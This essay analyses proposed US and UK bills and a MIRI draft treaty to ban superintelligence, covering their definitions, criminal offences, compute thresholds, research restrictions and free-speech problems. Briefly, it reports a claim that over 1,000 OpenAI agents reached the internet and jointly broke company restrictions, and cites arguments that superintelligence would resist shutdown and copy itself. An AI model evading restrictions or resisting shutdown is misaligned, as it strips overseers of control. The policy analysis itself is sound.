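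The difference would matter in court, because a model that translates, writes software and summarises contracts as well as a competent professional arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks but may not exceed them in most domains. Under either version, the prosecution would have to establish which people to compare the model with, since one that outperforms the average adult at chemistry may be far worse than a chemist. The phrase about easy modification would also make developers responsible for what other people could make their models do with a little retraining, which is a particular problem for open release.

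The second definition avoids comparisons with people, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. A jury would have to rely on expert predictions about an event that has never happened.

### The precursor characteristics

A prosecutor would rarely need to prove that a system was a superintelligence, because the bill also bans systems that might lead to one. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, describes these provisions in the libertarian magazine Reason. A "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. Using a system only inside a company counts as deploying it.

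The first characteristic is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" research and development in AI. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have also said the bill would stop AI from subverting shutdown commands and developing biochemical weapons, so those abilities are probably on the list too.

The American bill's phrase "could lead to" is even looser than the wording of the 1950 offence, which covered agreeing to "perform any act" that would "substantially contribute" to a dictatorship. But the bill applies its phrase to a feature of a system, so prosecutors must first find a system with that feature, and a scientist who has only written a paper doesn't have one. If the six characteristics are only examples, however, a prosecutor could add others, such as a better memory, and a developer could not know in advance which ones. A court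 might well find that too vague. Congress could avoid the problem by making the list exhaustive.

According to the sponsors' summaries, the ban on superintelligence itself applies to people who develop or deploy it, while the ban on precursors also applies to people who possess or fund them. This covers many more people. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights possesses the model, even if they only study it. An investor who buys new shares in an AI company helps to fund its models, and a customer who pays for a monthly subscription arguably does too.

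Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk, which here would presumably be the risk that the system has a listed characteristic. This requirement would protect someone who downloads a model to translate letters without knowing that it can break into computers, but it might no longer protect her if she reads a report about this ability and keeps the file. The offence would probably deter security researchers first, because they read such reports most closely.

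His main objection is that the bill would ban AI that is already in use. The sponsors claim in their own press release that existing models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities. The word "greatly" leaves some room for argument. In early November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A court might not regard doubling as a great acceleration. But the bill does not qualify "automate", which, read literally, could include a program that tries hundreds of training settings overnight and keeps the best.

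The sponsors might answer that they want to stop the leading companies now, and their bill would have a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models. That answer is reasonable for a company that can retrain its model, but less so for a university that has downloaded the same model and cannot remove the ability. Unless Congress gave those who already had such models time to comply, the university could be committing an offence on the day the law took effect.

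### The pause and the penalties

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

The pause's effect on researchers depends on how the bill defines "advanced", and the sponsors' summary gives no threshold. A high compute threshold would not affect nearly all university experiments, whereas a test based on abilities could stop a small experiment that produced a surprisingly capable model.

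The penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the prohibitions. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

The word "circumvent" could expose authors to prosecution. If the pause applied above a computation threshold, the researcher's more efficient training method would help companies stay below it. She would not have attempted to circumvent the pause if she published the method to help hospitals. But if she wrote that she hoped to make the pause pointless, a prosecutor could use that sentence to argue that publishing the paper was an attempt. A drafter should limit the word to people who train or run systems.

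The sponsors' summary does not mention an exemption for research or speech. Even without one, the verbs protect papers and lectures fairly well, because describing a system is not the same as deploying it. Experiments would have much less protection, since a scientist studying why a model resists shutdown usually needs a model that resists it.

### A shorter bill on self-improvement

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Reason points out that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. He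 thought it might win some Republican votes.

A short bill would have an advantage because Congress would not have to define superintelligence. Companies carry out self-improvement with particular machines, and an inspector could look for it in their records. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. If the short bill copied the existing bill's wording, it would ban any system *capable* of automating AI research, even one that a mathematician used only to check proofs.

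A narrower version would ban the activity. Congress could forbid companies to let an AI system design and train its successor unless a qualified person had reviewed and approved each stage. The law would have to require review as well as approval, because otherwise a company could employ someone to approve every stage without examining it. Like Amodei's proposed waiting period, this rule would restrict what a company does with a model, and people could still write about self-improving systems as freely as they do now. It would provide less safety, however, because a company could own a system capable of improving itself and run it without inspectors' knowledge.

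### Superintelligence in the British bill

The fullest version of the British bill is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

Section 3 of the May draft defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the same definition from Sobel's bill, except with "capability" instead of "capabilities". The bill also keeps the draft's three aims of banning superintelligence, controlling its precursors and seeking an international agreement. Other clauses may differ in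 detail between the draft and the bill he introduced.

This definition avoids the American problem of comparing machines with people. A system that designed drugs better than any chemist would not qualify unless it also threatened the state. But the definition does not mention intelligence or autonomy, so a fairly simple system could qualify. Suppose a model can disable the computers that police use to answer emergency calls, but only when a skilled criminal directs it. The police could then be "render[ed] ineffective", and a prosecutor might argue that this seriously damages national security. The drafters could exclude most ordinary hacking tools by requiring that the system be able to act without meaningful human direction, a condition they included for precursor skills.

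### Precursor skills and Article 10

Section 5 requires ministers to designate four abilities as "ASI precursor skills" (artificial superintelligence): breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. The system must be able to do these things "independently", which excludes a tool that a person directs step by step.

The descriptions are still broad. An AI that runs an online shop without supervision could meet the test for acquiring money if it earns enough to buy services. High-risk technologies include vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", so a program that could design a family car by itself might also qualify if a court thought the car posed a substantial risk to public safety.

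The definition of the manipulation skill contains the draft's only reference to freedom of expression. The skill is an ability to persuade or deceive people into doing things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that are materially contrary to public safety, public health or national security. The definition excludes anything the persuaded people do that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. A chatbot could therefore have the skill if it talks patients into stopping essential medicine, but not merely because it talks them into signing a petition against a vaccine, since signing a petition is protected expression.

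This carve-out protects what the chatbot's listeners say, but not someone who publishes a study of how the chatbot persuades them. It also does not apply to the other three skills or to the main offence. Its limits depend on Article 10, which allows proportionate restrictions, so a developer may not know whether the carve-out covers a particular action until a judge decides. The general savings clause in the American Internal Security Act had much the same defect.

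British researchers would have some protection outside the bill. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to interpret statutes compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights as far as possible. But judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament the way American courts can strike down a statute. If no compatible reading is possible, they can only declare the Act incompatible, and it remains in force unless Parliament or ministers change it.

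### Research aims as "accelerants"

Section 6 applies to research aims. An "ASI precursor accelerant" is "a technological or scientific objective" that ministers have designated and that could reasonably be expected, if achieved, to make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Ministers must designate automated AI research and development, which means the objective of enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of this work "with material autonomy". Examples of the work range from choosing hypotheses to manufacturing chips. A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

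Under section 14, anyone who intentionally engages in activities within the description of an accelerant commits an offence and can be imprisoned for life. The draft sets no minimum amount of computation and does not require the activities to succeed. A doctoral student who lets a small model on her laptop propose and test improvements to an even smaller one overnight is arguably pursuing the forbidden objective, even if her program can do nothing more dangerous than sort photographs. A theorist who works on the same problem with pencil and paper may be too, because the draft does not define "activities".

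The condition about human approval is useful because it protects a scientist who uses AI tools but approves each stage of the work, and because an inspector could check whether it is met. A statute could forbid people to *run* an autonomous research system above a certain size, which would not restrict the theorist and probably not the student either. The draft's provision instead bases the offence on an objective, so it comes closer to punishing an idea than anything else in the draft, although the prosecution would still have to prove some activity.

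Ministers could designate other research aims later. The drafters evidently meant both Houses of Parliament to approve each addition, but a numbering mistake attaches that requirement to the wrong subsection. Read literally, the bill would let ministers make a new line of research a crime through regulations that take effect unless one House objects. A court might correct such an obvious mistake, but criminal statutes should not depend on courts to fix their drafting.

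### "Facilitate" and the research defence

Under section 7, a person commits the main offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate the development of" one, or by recklessly running the risk of doing either. In *Hansen*, the U.S. Supreme Court read facilitation as deliberately helping with a specific illegal act. The British draft defines it far more broadly, to include work on an accelerant and any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill.

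This greatly weakens the mental element. Suppose a bank's security team trains a model to find weaknesses in the bank's own network without human help. The team intends to make the model better at breaking into computers, but may never have thought about superintelligence. Under the draft, the improvement itself counts as facilitation, so the team could be guilty of the *intentional* offence, which also carries a life sentence.

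Under section 7(3), defendants cannot escape conviction by showing that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind", that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that their work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

A drafter has a sensible reason to refuse a research defence, because a company building a superintelligence could always say that it was looking for new medicines, and a general exemption might let it carry on. But the drafter can deny the company that excuse and still allow it to the bank. The intentional offence could require that the defendant intended to produce a superintelligence, or knew that a particular project aimed to produce one. A company that hid its aim would then be harder to convict, so the drafter might keep a separate offence for training very large models without permission.

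Section 8 of the draft defines recklessness without requiring that the accused was aware of the risk, which English judges have required in criminal damage cases since 2003. A person is reckless under section 8 if there was a substantial risk that their work "could" facilitate a superintelligence and they failed to give that risk the due consideration that a reasonable person with the same expertise would have given it. This standard is close to negligence, although the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

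The draft also presumes that the risk was substantial if the person's activities resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill or were "materially connected with" one. Failure to follow the government's rules on precautions is normally enough to prove recklessness. The court must also consider any extra precautions the accused took, except those meant to manage a superintelligence once it existed, such as work on containing it. The judge can still consider that work in sentencing.

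Oddly, section 7(3) applies only to the intentional offence. A scientist accused of recklessness could still argue that a reasonable person would have done the same research, but that argument would not help the bank's security team if it were charged with intentional facilitation.

Section 22 gives individuals a general defence if they prove that they did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A scientist who considered the risk and honestly judged it to be small would have trouble proving that they could not reasonably have known.

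Section 13 is much better for researchers. It requires ministers to set precautions for developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Ministers must explain to Parliament what threat each precaution addresses and why the rules go no further than necessary. Anyone who breaks the rules without a reasonable excuse faces a fine. A developer can read the rules before she starts, and people can still publish the material she filters out.

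### Forfeiture and orders to stop

Section 17 requires the court to order forfeiture of any relevant item used in or produced by the development of a superintelligence when someone is convicted of developing or facilitating it. These items include model weights, code and "technical documentation, research records, and design specifications", along with every copy. The court must then order their destruction unless they are needed for an investigation or as evidence.

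Destroying the weights of a dangerous system makes sense, but destroying the research records may remove the only account of how it became dangerous, which other scientists could use to recognise the next one. The draft has no exception for such use, or for papers the accused had already published. Read literally, the order could cover library copies, though a judge would probably try to avoid that result. The American proposal seems narrower on this point, because the sponsors' summary refers only to supervising the destruction of superintelligence itself.

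Ministers could also act before any trial. Section 26 lets the Home Secretary order a person to stop a "specified activity" if he reasonably believes that the person is likely to break the law and that continuing the activity would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. He does not need a judge's permission, and the section sets no maximum period. Publishing a paper is an activity, so an order could be a prior restraint, stopping a paper before it is published. A separate emergency power in section 29 has more safeguards, since each order is limited to six months and the minister must consider whether something less restrictive would work.

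Section 25 would also restrict publication by letting inspectors who test a company's model forbid the company from keeping or disclosing the detailed results. This would stop developers from training models to pass the tests, but it could also stop a company scientist from publishing a dangerous fault that the inspectors found in the model.

### The kill-switch amendment

Sobel has also worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a separate bill on cyber security. The amendment would let a minister order data centres in the United Kingdom to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can escape human oversight, "autonomously compromise national security" and "upend international stability".

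The natural reading is that a system must be able to do all three. The word "autonomously" also excludes a tool that is dangerous only when a person directs it, whereas section 3 of the May draft does not exclude such tools. But "upend international stability" is vaguer than anything in section 3, and two diplomats could easily disagree about what counts.

A vague emergency power over buildings does less harm than a vague criminal offence, because it does not expose a scientist to prison for misjudging what she may study. Shutting down data centres could still interrupt a lot of speech, since they may also hold newspapers' websites and universities' files. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment. The government has rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

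### Why the sponsors want to act early

Sobel mainly argues that there would be no second chance. In PoliticsHome, he wrote that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and that it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. If he is right, an offence that applies only to the finished system is almost useless, and prosecutors need an offence they can charge at an earlier stage.

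The American sponsors rely more on recent events. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The press release also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if they could not keep their models safe, but says none has taken meaningful steps to honour that promise.

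These are good reasons to regulate the companies that train the most capable models, even before anything goes wrong, but much weaker reasons to prosecute a student with a laptop. Broad verbs make evasion harder. With narrower ones, a company could have one firm pay for a project, a second hold the weights and a third describe the work as medical research. But a conspiracy charge could deal with firms that had agreed to divide the work this way.

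Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes the American bill altogether. In a statement published by ITIF (2026), he called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Better drafting cannot fully answer an objection to any ban, but it could preserve some of these benefits, because his argument applies most strongly to the precursor clauses. A model that speeds up AI research may also speed up cancer research long before anyone could call it a superintelligence.

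### The six people under both bills

The American bill would not cover the advocate, because writing an essay is not developing, possessing, funding or deploying anything. Even if the bill did cover her, *Brandenburg* would protect her. Under the British bill, her essay is arguably an activity "designed to facilitate" superintelligence, because she hopes it will persuade people to build it. A judge would probably read section 7 more narrowly to protect political argument, but one sentence in the bill could have settled the point.

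The member faces more legal risk. The American bill makes funding an offence, and she might not be able to rely on *Scales* because the bill punishes an act rather than membership. If she has heard that the society's officers are training a model that can automate AI research, and she keeps paying her thirty dollars a month, a prosecutor could call her reckless. Under section 22 of the British draft, someone who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence is also guilty of that offence. If paying a subscription counts as participating, she would have to prove that she could not reasonably have known.

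An American teacher could lecture on training methods, but existing law would make her an accomplice if she deliberately helped a student commit the offence. A practical class would be riskier, because she might possess a model with a listed characteristic. In Britain, the word "facilitate" could cover the lecture itself. If a lecturer there knew that one of her 300 students was working on an illegal training run, a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable lecturer would have continued the course.

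The researcher could publish her cheaper training method in the United States, unless she was trying to help someone circumvent the pause. Under the British draft, the method is not an accelerant, because she did not aim to let AI systems do the research or design the method to improve a precursor skill. But she could still be prosecuted for the reckless offence. If a company later uses the method to train a model that is better at breaking into computers, a prosecutor could argue that her work was "materially connected with" the improvement, and the draft would then presume a substantial risk. A reasonable scientist might well have published the method, but the researcher would have to argue this years later, after the harm had occurred.

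The developer who posts her hospital model would probably be guilty under the American bill on several grounds, unless the First Amendment protected the release. She would have developed and possessed a system that can hack into computers, and probably deployed it. The scientists who download the weights to check her paper would possess it too. Under the British draft, she would have committed the intentional offence if she trained the model to break into networks, and perhaps the reckless one if the model acquired the ability by accident. The draft requires ministers to create a scheme that encourages people to report accidents without fear of prosecution. The scheme could help her if she had taken the required precautions and reported the ability when she found it, but it probably wouldn't if she then posted the weights.

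Both bills cover a developer even if he insists that he is only improving a product. This coverage is the best argument for the precursor clauses, since an offence that depended on his declared aim would miss him. But a prosecutor can convict him without an offence of possessing, funding or facilitating. She needs to prove only what his system can do, that he trained or ran it, and that he knew of the risk or ignored it.

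## Whether a law on conduct alone can work

A drafter can reach an offence that narrow by starting with broad words and cutting them down. The offence below is an invention, for illustration only, and belongs to neither bill. It starts like this:

> A person who develops superintelligence, or facilitates its development, commits an offence.

"Facilitates" causes the same problem here as in section 7 of the British draft. On a broad reading, the sentence covers all six people, including the advocate if her essay persuades an engineer to join the project. It also covers people who don't know they are helping.

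### Cutting the offence down

The drafter begins with the act:

> A person commits an offence by using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a system, or by running a system that anyone trained in that way after this Act came into force.

The date matters because Llama 3.1 passed the limit in 2024, and anyone still running a copy would otherwise become a criminal. The limit exempts the advocate, the member, the teacher and the researcher, at least as principal offenders, because none of them trains or runs anything so large. People can check the limit with arithmetic, but it allows some dangerous systems and forbids some harmless ones. It exempts the developer who trained her hospital model with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, even though that model is dangerous. A builder can also stop just short of the limit, or take a large open model and train it further. The harmless systems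 it forbids include a very large model for translation.

Next comes the mental element:

> The person must know that the training passed that limit.

The knowledge requirement has to concern the number of operations. If the prosecution had to prove that the builder knew his system was a superintelligence, he could insist, perhaps sincerely, that he was only improving a product. Of the six people, this requirement mainly helps the releaser, who may run and repost somebody else's model with no way to find out how its developer trained it. The American bill is stricter because, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), its prison sentences could apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate it recklessly.

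If a law requires knowledge, people can avoid liability by taking care not to know. A manager may avoid asking for the total number of operations used in training, or three firms may each do part of the training and never add up their shares. American courts generally treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, which would cover the manager. A separate duty to count operations, backed by a fine, would cover the firms.

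The drafter then excludes speech:

> Publishing, teaching or advocating anything is not an offence under this Act, and does not make anyone guilty of another person's offence.

The second half of that sentence matters more than the first, because the general criminal law punishes people who help or encourage others to commit a crime. The second half protects the English advocate who tells engineers to ignore the ban, the teacher with one suspect student among three hundred, and the researcher whose method a builder later uses. Unfortunately, it also protects the teacher who spends the night on the phone correcting the builder's code, and the speaker who urges a company's engineers to start the forbidden run at once. The drafter should remove that protection from both by making exceptions for incitement and for individual help to someone the speaker knows is planning or carrying out such a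 run. She should also define publishing to cover papers and source code but not weights. Otherwise a builder who had finished his run unnoticed could ask a friend to post the weights, and the friend could claim to be a publisher.

Last comes a savings clause. A general promise to respect freedom of speech would free nobody, as the one in the 1950 Act showed. A specific clause can do more:

> Nobody commits or assists an offence under this Act by joining or paying an association, unless they intend the money to pay for a forbidden run.

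This protects the member, who can keep paying thirty dollars a month for the magazine even after she hears rumours about the data centre. Her money may still free up other money for the machines, but the drafter accepts that. Exempting "research" as well would also protect the builder, because he can describe everything he does as research.

The statute then covers only the builder, and the releaser if she knowingly trained or ran a system above the limit. It hardly restricts ideas. But it no longer covers the researcher's paper, from which the builder can learn how to do with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations what used to take 10<sup>25</sup>.

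### A treaty that restricts research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concluded that a limit on training cannot last unless governments also restrict such papers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states.

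The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that several existing models exceeded. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to disclose the code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be limited to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which covers a gap in the invented offence. The draft also presumes a developer's purpose by treating unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence.

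Other proposals restrict only computation. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) summarises his treaty as a ban on systems above an agreed threshold, with emergency plans, an enforcement agency and whistleblower protection. The summary does not list a ban on research. Miotti founded ControlAI, whose British bill does restrict research aims.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

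1. Better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed.
2. Ways of spreading training over many places so that it escapes monitoring or the thresholds.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the treaty's technical body would class each restricted activity as "Controlled" or "Banned". Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it, but the article leaves open whether scientists may publish it. Governments would have to prevent Banned Research and could not assist, encourage or share it, including by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance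 general abilities.

These duties bind governments, so each country would have to pass its own laws and set its own penalties under Article IX. Scher and colleagues suggest governments could start with the publication and funding of research. If a legislature copied the article's verbs into a criminal statute, the statute would again cover teachers and probably advocates, because an essay can "encourage" research.

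The researcher's method clearly falls within the first category. It greatly cuts the cost of training general-purpose models, and her interest in hospitals would not exempt her because the method works for every other use too. If the division classed her work as Banned, she could not publish or teach it. She could ask for a ruling beforehand, which is better than waiting for a prosecutor. But the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately for thirty days if he thought delay was a security risk, and for longer if the United States and China agreed. Under Article IX, officials might also interview her, track where she worked, or place auditors in her laboratory.

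### The argument for restricting it

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their argument for doing it anyway can be set out in five steps:

1. What a model can do depends on how much computation goes into training it and on how efficient the training methods are.
2. A compute threshold limits only the computation.
3. Researchers keep improving the methods, so a given ability needs less computation every year.
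4. Below a certain size, inspectors cannot find or watch the computers.
5. Unless somebody stops the research, a dangerous system will therefore eventually need only computers that nobody is watching.

They add that averages don't show sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to the 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that they rely on. Another jump of that size might come with little warning. Someone might also find a way to build AI that is unrelated to today's methods and needs far fewer chips.

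If methods keep improving, any fixed threshold will eventually fail. But this justifies banning publication to preserve the threshold only if the ban would slow the research substantially, including research that companies already keep secret, and would do less harm than the alternatives. Both of those claims are much harder to establish than the first.

Secrecy is also harder to keep in AI than it was for nuclear weapons. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a history posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI researchers take their knowledge with them when they change companies, and that AI developers can rent chips, whereas building a bomb required large, visible factories. Governments could control the chips but not the knowledge researchers take with them.

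### How long a threshold lasts

Let *N* be the number of operations that some dangerous ability requires today, and let *g* be the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. After *t* years the same ability requires:

operations = *N* ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, an ability that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations now would need 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, in three years. The hypothetical offence would then no longer cover someone who built a system with that ability, and even the treaty's lower limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have stopped covering them after about two years.

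Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct check for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. The yearly savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper describes the method as "quite unreliable" because there were so few models to compare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a total gain of about 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had found over about a decade. Spread evenly over ten years, the lower figure is about 2.25-fold a year.

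| Yearly gain | What 10<sup>25</sup> operations becomes in three years | Time until it falls below 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 years |
| 2.25 times | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.8 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 year |

The disagreement changes the date by a couple of years, but the dangerous level falls at every rate in the table. Even at the slowest rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the dangerous level lasts little more than three years. At the fastest, the dangerous level falls within three years to the level at which the treaty stops monitoring.

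However, the even rate is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computation, to one change, the replacement of an older design by the transformer. This supports the worry about sudden jumps, but it also means that progress might be much slower than average for a few years. The paper also found that efficiency gains depend on scale. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain over a decade might have been only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware. This is encouraging for anyone who fears what people will build on small computers, but it is weak evidence about runs near the treaty's limit, which is a hundred million times larger.

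### Lower limits and fewer chips

Congress could have an agency lower the threshold every year and announce each reduction in advance, so that developers knew what they could lawfully train. To offset a threefold yearly gain, a limit that starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in five years and to less than 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> in ten. By the treaty's estimate of the speed of an H100, a common AI chip, one chip could reach the ten-year limit in about two days. The offence would by then cover a student with a rented chip, and the law would lose most of the advantage of a high threshold.

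Falling prices make the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost of a given ability by a factor of nearly 60 in three years. At two dollars a chip-hour and the treaty's fairly optimistic chip speed, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $5.6 million today. Three years later, a builder might get the same result for about $95,000.

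Lowering the limit also requires an agency to know how fast methods are improving, and it learns much of this from published papers. If researchers stopped publishing, the agency would have to rely on monitored training runs, and it would know least about the secret methods most likely to make the limit ineffective.

Controlling chips is a better reply, because it limits what builders can do regardless of what they have read. The MIRI draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be housed in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. A builder with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> and twenty years to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. A legislature could require owners to register such clusters without restricting what anyone writes.

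This control also becomes less effective as methods improve. With threefold gains each year, after three years those 16 chips could finish in about nine months a run that would have taken them twenty years. Inspectors could respond by looking for smaller clusters, but Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult to find. Chip controls therefore only delay the problem, though perhaps for several years longer than a threshold alone would.

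A domestic statute could also borrow the treaty's rule that training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations may use only techniques on an approved list, without also adopting the treaty's ban on publication. The researcher could publish her method, but a company could not use it in a large run until officials had added it to the list. Because this rule restricts what people do with machines, it is much easier to defend in an American court than a rule against her paper. It would not stop a group working in secret below the monitored level, where the treaty relies on the research ban.

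### The cost to safety research

A research ban would also slow the work that is meant to make it unnecessary. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only under conditions that may include a strong field of alignment research with years of success. Scientists in that field study how training shapes a model's behaviour, and their findings often make models more capable too. For example, researchers concerned with safety helped develop training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This method made models better at following instructions and much more useful as products.

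The draft restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or weaken verification, and the technical body could permit training runs for safety evaluations. But Article VIII contains no express exemption for safety research, so a scientist whose method made models both safer and more capable would need a ruling. She might get one quickly, but needing one might lead her to choose another subject.

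### Whether legal risk deters researchers

In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses they had found in a system for marking digital music. The recording industry had warned them that presenting it might expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law in the *Corley* case. The Act has an exemption for encryption research, and the industry later said it had never meant to sue. Felten's group took the industry to court and presented the paper that August. Despite the exemption, the paper was delayed by several months, and a less prominent scientist might have given up.

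The German law on hacking tools had a similar effect. Programmers took software off German websites because of what the law might mean, before any court had interpreted it. The British government has acknowledged that AI developers avoided testing whether their models could produce abuse images, because a test that produced one was a crime. In both cases people gave up useful work without waiting for a prosecution.

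The sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed American scientists whose federal grants had come under attack in Congress in 2003. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. Her survey suggests that political criticism, even without the threat of prison, can change what scientists study, but it does not measure the effect of a criminal statute.

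Supporters of a research ban can use the same evidence. Scher and colleagues expect restrictions to work largely because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. According to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, prosecutions for disclosing nuclear secrets were rare but deterred others. In January 2012, flu scientists voluntarily paused some H5N1 experiments for a planned 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. But a rule that relies on researchers' good behaviour has the most effect on those least likely to do harm. When American biologists called for a pause in genetic engineering in 1974, Soviet scientists carried on.

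These examples come from other fields, and none of them shows how many AI papers a particular statute would prevent. But they give drafters a reason to prefer limits that researchers can check for themselves, such as whether an experiment will use 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A scientist has no comparable way to tell whether her experiment will "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and if the penalty is severe, she will probably avoid even legal research that might seem to.

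### What a treaty cannot change

Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. If the United States joined one that banned publication, the government might argue that Congress had to enforce the ban. That argument would fail because an international agreement cannot free Congress from the Constitution's limits, as a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

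Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England, and Dorothy Smith killed hers, an army officer, in Japan. Military courts tried both women without a jury, under a federal statute that covered civilians accompanying the armed forces abroad. The government defended the statute partly as a way of carrying out its agreements with Britain and Japan. The Supreme Court upheld the trials in 1956, but it later reheard the cases and ruled that the military could not try civilian dependants for capital crimes in peacetime.

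Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, answered that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power on the Congress" free from constitutional restraints. Article VI gives federal laws supremacy if Congress makes them "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but gives it to treaties made "under the Authority of the United States", a difference the government could cite in its favor. Black explained that the framers had chosen the second phrase to keep older treaties in force, including those that ended the Revolutionary War. If a treaty could override the Bill of Rights, the President and the Senate could in effect amend the Constitution without following the amendment procedure.

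Two other justices agreed only with the result, and limited their reasoning to capital cases. But lawyers now treat Black's principle as settled, and the Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution applies it to both statutes and treaties. A treaty can still add to Congress's power. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down an earlier law passed without a treaty. A treaty on AI might similarly strengthen Congress's power to regulate chips, but it could not remove a researcher's right to challenge a ban on her paper. Mark and Scher reached their conclusions about prior restraint two months before Scher and his MIRI colleagues published the treaty, and ratifying it would not change those conclusions.

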